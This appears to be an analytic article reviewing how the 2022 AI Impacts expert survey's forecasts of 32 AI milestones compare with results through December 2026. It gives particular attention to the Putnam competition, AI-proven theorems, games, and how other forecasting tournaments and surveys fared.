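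**Explaining moves.** Levermore also reversed this ruling, but in the other direction. One reader had played part of a chess game in which ChatGPT explained its moves well until it began making illegal ones. Levermore then had it explain its moves in Scrabble and describe what a game-playing program might be doing in an Atari game. This is weak evidence for a task that covers any game a machine can play well. But the explanation only has to feel "concise and complete to a layman", so a convincing explanation might pass even if it had nothing to do with how the program chose its move.

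In Levermore's first version, the score was 0.19. The change to 0.21 came entirely from the ruling on explaining moves.

In its answers to critics, AI Impacts advises readers to treat the survey's forecasts as "rough estimates" and lists the experts' inconsistent and unreliable predictions among the survey's most serious weaknesses. Grace and colleagues add that respondents disagree so widely that few of them can be close to the truth, but that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging helps when the errors point in different directions and cancel out. It does not help with poker, where the median respondent placed in the future a milestone that had been reached three years before the survey.

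## Where the 2022 forecasts stand in December 2026

By Alexander's count, AI had done nine of the 32 tasks by mid-2023. The table covers the other 23. The clearest developments since then have been in mathematics.

| Task | 2022 median | Status | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 2027 | Reached | December 2025 | Official graders gave an AI entry a top-three score |
| Publishable theorems | 2037 | Disputed | 2026, if reached | AI proves such theorems, but people have mostly chosen the problems |
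| Transcribe speech | 2027 | Disputed | 2022, if reached | Alexander's two tables disagree |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2027 | Disputed | 2021, if reached | Alexander's two tables disagree |
| Random computer game | 2032 | Open | December 2026 | Strong results on a related test |
| Angry Birds | 2024 | Open, forecast date passed | Mid-2023 | Alexander: not reached |
| StarCraft from video | 2025 | Open, forecast date passed | Mid-2023 | Alexander: not reached |
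| Translate ordinary text; read text aloud; phone banking | 2027 | Open | Mid-2023 | Alexander: not reached |
| Song in a given artist's style | 2027 | Open | Mid-2023 | Alexander: not reached |
| Fold laundry; assemble any LEGO set | 2027 | Open | Mid-2023 | Alexander: not reached |
| All Atari games; half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2027 | Open | Mid-2023 | Alexander: not reached |
| Recognise an object after one picture; laws of a virtual world | 2027 | Open | Mid-2023 | Alexander: not reached |
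| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 2028 | Open | Mid-2023 | Alexander: not reached |
| Top 40 song | 2029 | Open | Mid-2023 | Alexander: not reached |
| Unknown language from one bilingual text; Go with a human's amount of practice; 5 km race; bestselling novel or story | 2032 | Open | Mid-2023 | Alexander: not reached |

For 18 of these tasks, the table has nothing later than Alexander's rulings. "Open" means that their present status is unsettled, not that AI still fails at them or that no lab has tried them. AI can probably do some of them by now.

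Half of the 32 median forecasts fall in 2027. Respondents answered in the summer of 2022, so their five-year forecasts come due in the summer of 2027, and none can yet be shown to be too optimistic. Even then it may be too early to judge them, since a task could be feasible by mid-2027 but not demonstrated by a lab until 2028.

However, these 16 forecasts can soon be judged as a group. If they were well calibrated, AI should be able to do about eight of the tasks by the summer of 2027. It had done three by mid-2023 and has since done a fourth, the Putnam. If it can do more than four of the other twelve by the summer of 2027, the forecasts will have been too cautious as a group.

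### The Putnam competition

The survey asked when AI would perform as well as "the best human entrants" in the Putnam, a six-hour mathematics exam for undergraduates in North America. According to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), 4,335 students took part on 6 December 2025. The top score was 110 out of 120, and the median was 2.

The competition's own graders also marked six sets of AI answers, knowing that AI had written them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing project, reports that the best entry scored 86%, or about 103 points. It came from an open Chinese model, DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, working inside a program that organised its attempts. The score was below the winner's 110 but enough for a place among the top three humans. This is good enough because the task refers to the best "entrants" in the plural.

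Other systems wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the exam time. One of the others took 518 minutes. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports solving 11 problems within nine hours. At ten points a problem, the eight proofs AxiomProver finished in time would have earned 80 points, so the Lean results alone would not meet the survey's milestone if the exam's time limit applied, though the survey's wording does not mention a limit.

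AI therefore met this standard about a year and a half before the 2022 survey's median date and about 25 years before the 2016 survey's median of 2051. The task became feasible even earlier, because Axiom had built its prover in the company's "first few months".

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, scored just under 5% on it. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 contest. A forecaster who looked only at public scores from early 2025 could easily have thought that 2027 was too soon.

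By October 2026, a system from the company Harmonic had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam questions, according to *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026). This is weaker evidence than the 2025 exam because solutions to the old problems were already public.

### Publishable theorems, and who proposes them

The other mathematics task is much harder to judge. The system must "routinely and autonomously" generate and prove theorems that top journals would publish "today".

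AI clearly meets the standard for quality. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists the main results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, using the company's model Claude. He released the proof in Lean, and it is reportedly about 17 million lines long.

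OpenAI's model arguably produces results **routinely**. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which Liu groups into 372 families of results, after the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14. The release amounts to roughly one manuscript for every 5.5 problems attempted, or one family for every 11. Human mathematicians also fail at most of the open problems they try, and no human produces hundreds of results at once.

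Smaller tests earlier in the year support the same conclusion. In February, eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their own current research for First Proof. The best system solved six, according to Liu. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model solved six or seven of ten in a second round in June.

The Riemann proof does not show that AI can work autonomously, since a mathematician took part. The October manuscripts are better evidence because OpenAI listed no human authors. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia had also written a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention, though Liu places it among the smaller results.

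In January, a forecaster writing in Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI progress, gave AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper from scratch in 2026 that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish. By August, the forecaster thought AI had done this "in spirit", but several people doubted that it could explain its results well enough to write the paper. That objection matters less for the survey, which asks for publishable theorems rather than a finished paper.

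The clause **"generating the theorems"** is the main reason for calling the task disputed. Liu separates discovery, which includes proposing conjectures, from problem solving, and the best-known results of 2026 are problem solving. Erdős had posed the unit-distance problem, and Bernhard Riemann had posed his hypothesis in the nineteenth century. OpenAI's October project also started from existing problems. In January, Axiom described the usual division of labour as "humans pose problems, machines find proofs". MathArena does not yet measure conjecturing, so high scores on it don't show that AI can generate theorems.

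How much this matters depends on how strictly one reads the clause. On a lenient reading, the system only has to state something new and prove it, which AI has arguably done already. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomial maps. The conjecture was old, but the map that refuted it was new. On a strict reading, the system must repeatedly choose questions that a top journal's editors would find interesting, without being given a list, and the published results do not show AI doing this.

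Having to invent its own theorems makes the task harder for a system, because it must also notice when they are false. *Beyond Benchmarks* altered statements from recent papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof in 72% of cases, and the next-best model did so in 38%. These figures are from spring 2026, and checking proofs in Lean removes much of the danger of accepting a false proof.

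But the survey question is only whether a leading lab could build such a system within a year. A lab could have one model propose thousands of statements, then pass them to the kind of system that produced the October results. The remaining doubt is whether enough of the statements would be interesting. There is a strong case that the task is already feasible, though nobody has demonstrated it in full.

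The forecasts look too late whether or not AI can already do the task. If the task became feasible in 2026, the 2022 median of 2037 was 11 years too late and the 2016 median of 2066 was 40 years too late. If AI needs another five years to learn to choose good theorems, the task will still become feasible before both dates.

### What would settle the other tasks

Angry Birds and StarCraft are the only open tasks whose forecast dates have passed, in the summers of 2024 and 2025 respectively. Only on these two could the 2022 respondents already have been too optimistic, and the lack of a champion program would not be enough to prove that they were.

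Results from other games are mixed. Planned Obsolescence reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and that a newer Claude model finished a related game in about 50 hours. In the card game Slay the Spire, AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. None of these games requires players to act as quickly as StarCraft does.

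There is more relevant evidence on the random computer game task, which had a median forecast of 2032. The ARC-AGI-3 test places a system in interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a special test setup. This result does not meet the survey's standard, which involves real games, including difficult ones, and allows under ten minutes of play. But it suggests that AI will achieve the task before 2032.

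For language and music, a successful product would not be enough. The wording in Grace and colleagues calls for specific comparisons:

- **Translation** has to match a fluent speaker with no training as a translator. That is a modest level of skill, but the system must reach it for most kinds of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic.
- **Reading aloud** has to fool an expert listener, which calls for a blind test against voice actors.
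- **Phone banking** has to annoy customers no more than human staff do. A bank might use a more annoying system because it is cheaper, so widespread use would prove little.
- **The song in an artist's style** needs a blind test too, this time with experienced listeners.

An AI-written Top 40 hit or bestseller would be good evidence that AI can do the other two creative tasks, but poor sales would be only weak evidence that it can't, because sales also depend on publicity and on who is credited.

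The robot tasks are easier to judge once someone tries them. For example, it would be clear whether a robot had beaten the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets. But partial successes can be mistaken for full ones. A robot that folds shirts neatly but slowly fails the laundry task, and one that can build only some LEGO sets fails the LEGO task.

### Early, late and undecided

The next table combines the nine tasks reached by mid-2023 with the results since then.

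| Group | Reached early | Disputed | Open, date passed | Open, not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and essays (4) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code (2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics and physics (3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Learning from few examples (3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Games (8) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Language and speech (6) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Music and fiction (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Robots (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
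| **All (32)** | **10** | **3** | **2** | **17** |

Ten forecasts were too late, and all three disputed ones would also be too late if AI were judged to have done the tasks. No forecast has clearly proved too early, though only those for Angry Birds and StarCraft could have by now.

Seven of the ten confirmed misses are in question answering, essays, code and mathematics, where AI works with text or symbols. This fits the pattern Levermore found in the 2016 forecasts, where text and code were ahead of expectations, while games and robots were behind. Planned Obsolescence found a similar ordering for a different set of forecasts, with mathematics well ahead of expectations by August 2026 and games a little ahead.

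The second half of the pattern is much less certain. The zeros for robots, music and speech partly reflect how little evidence the table includes about them after mid-2023. Progress in mathematics is also unusually easy to verify, since a computer can check a proof, while judging whether a song is convincing takes a panel of listeners. The respondents clearly underestimated AI's progress with text and symbols, but it is still unknown whether they judged robots and music any better.

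### Did other forecasters do better?

The closest comparison is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarises the institute's September 2025 check of the results, which found that both groups had underestimated progress on the tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuaLITY (reading comprehension). So the survey's respondents were not alone in being too cautious in 2022, and even skilled forecasters made the same error.

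In a later survey by the institute, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. GPT-5.2 did this soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

In spring 2026, the institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

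A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had better results. It asked 421 people for forecasts for the end of 2025, about a year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
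| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, and the only large miss was on Cybench. Still, four of the five outcomes were higher than the forecast. The respondents did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

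AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, so they were not a typical group of researchers. Short timelines do not seem to explain their success, because respondents with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The questions themselves probably helped more. AI Digest gave respondents the current scores, so they only had to extend a trend by one year. AI Impacts often asked for forecasts five or more years ahead, on tasks that mostly had no running score, and some of its background notes were years out of date. AI Digest's benchmark questions also depended on published results, while AI Impacts asked what the best labs could build, including things they had not announced.

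Errors in the two kinds of survey are also in different units. A benchmark forecast that is 20 points too low looks moderately wrong, but AI Impacts asked for dates, and a small error in the expected rate of progress can move a date by years. In the programming forecast, for example, the experts' figure for 2026 was 19 points below what GPT-5.2 soon scored, and their date for reaching that score was about five years too late.
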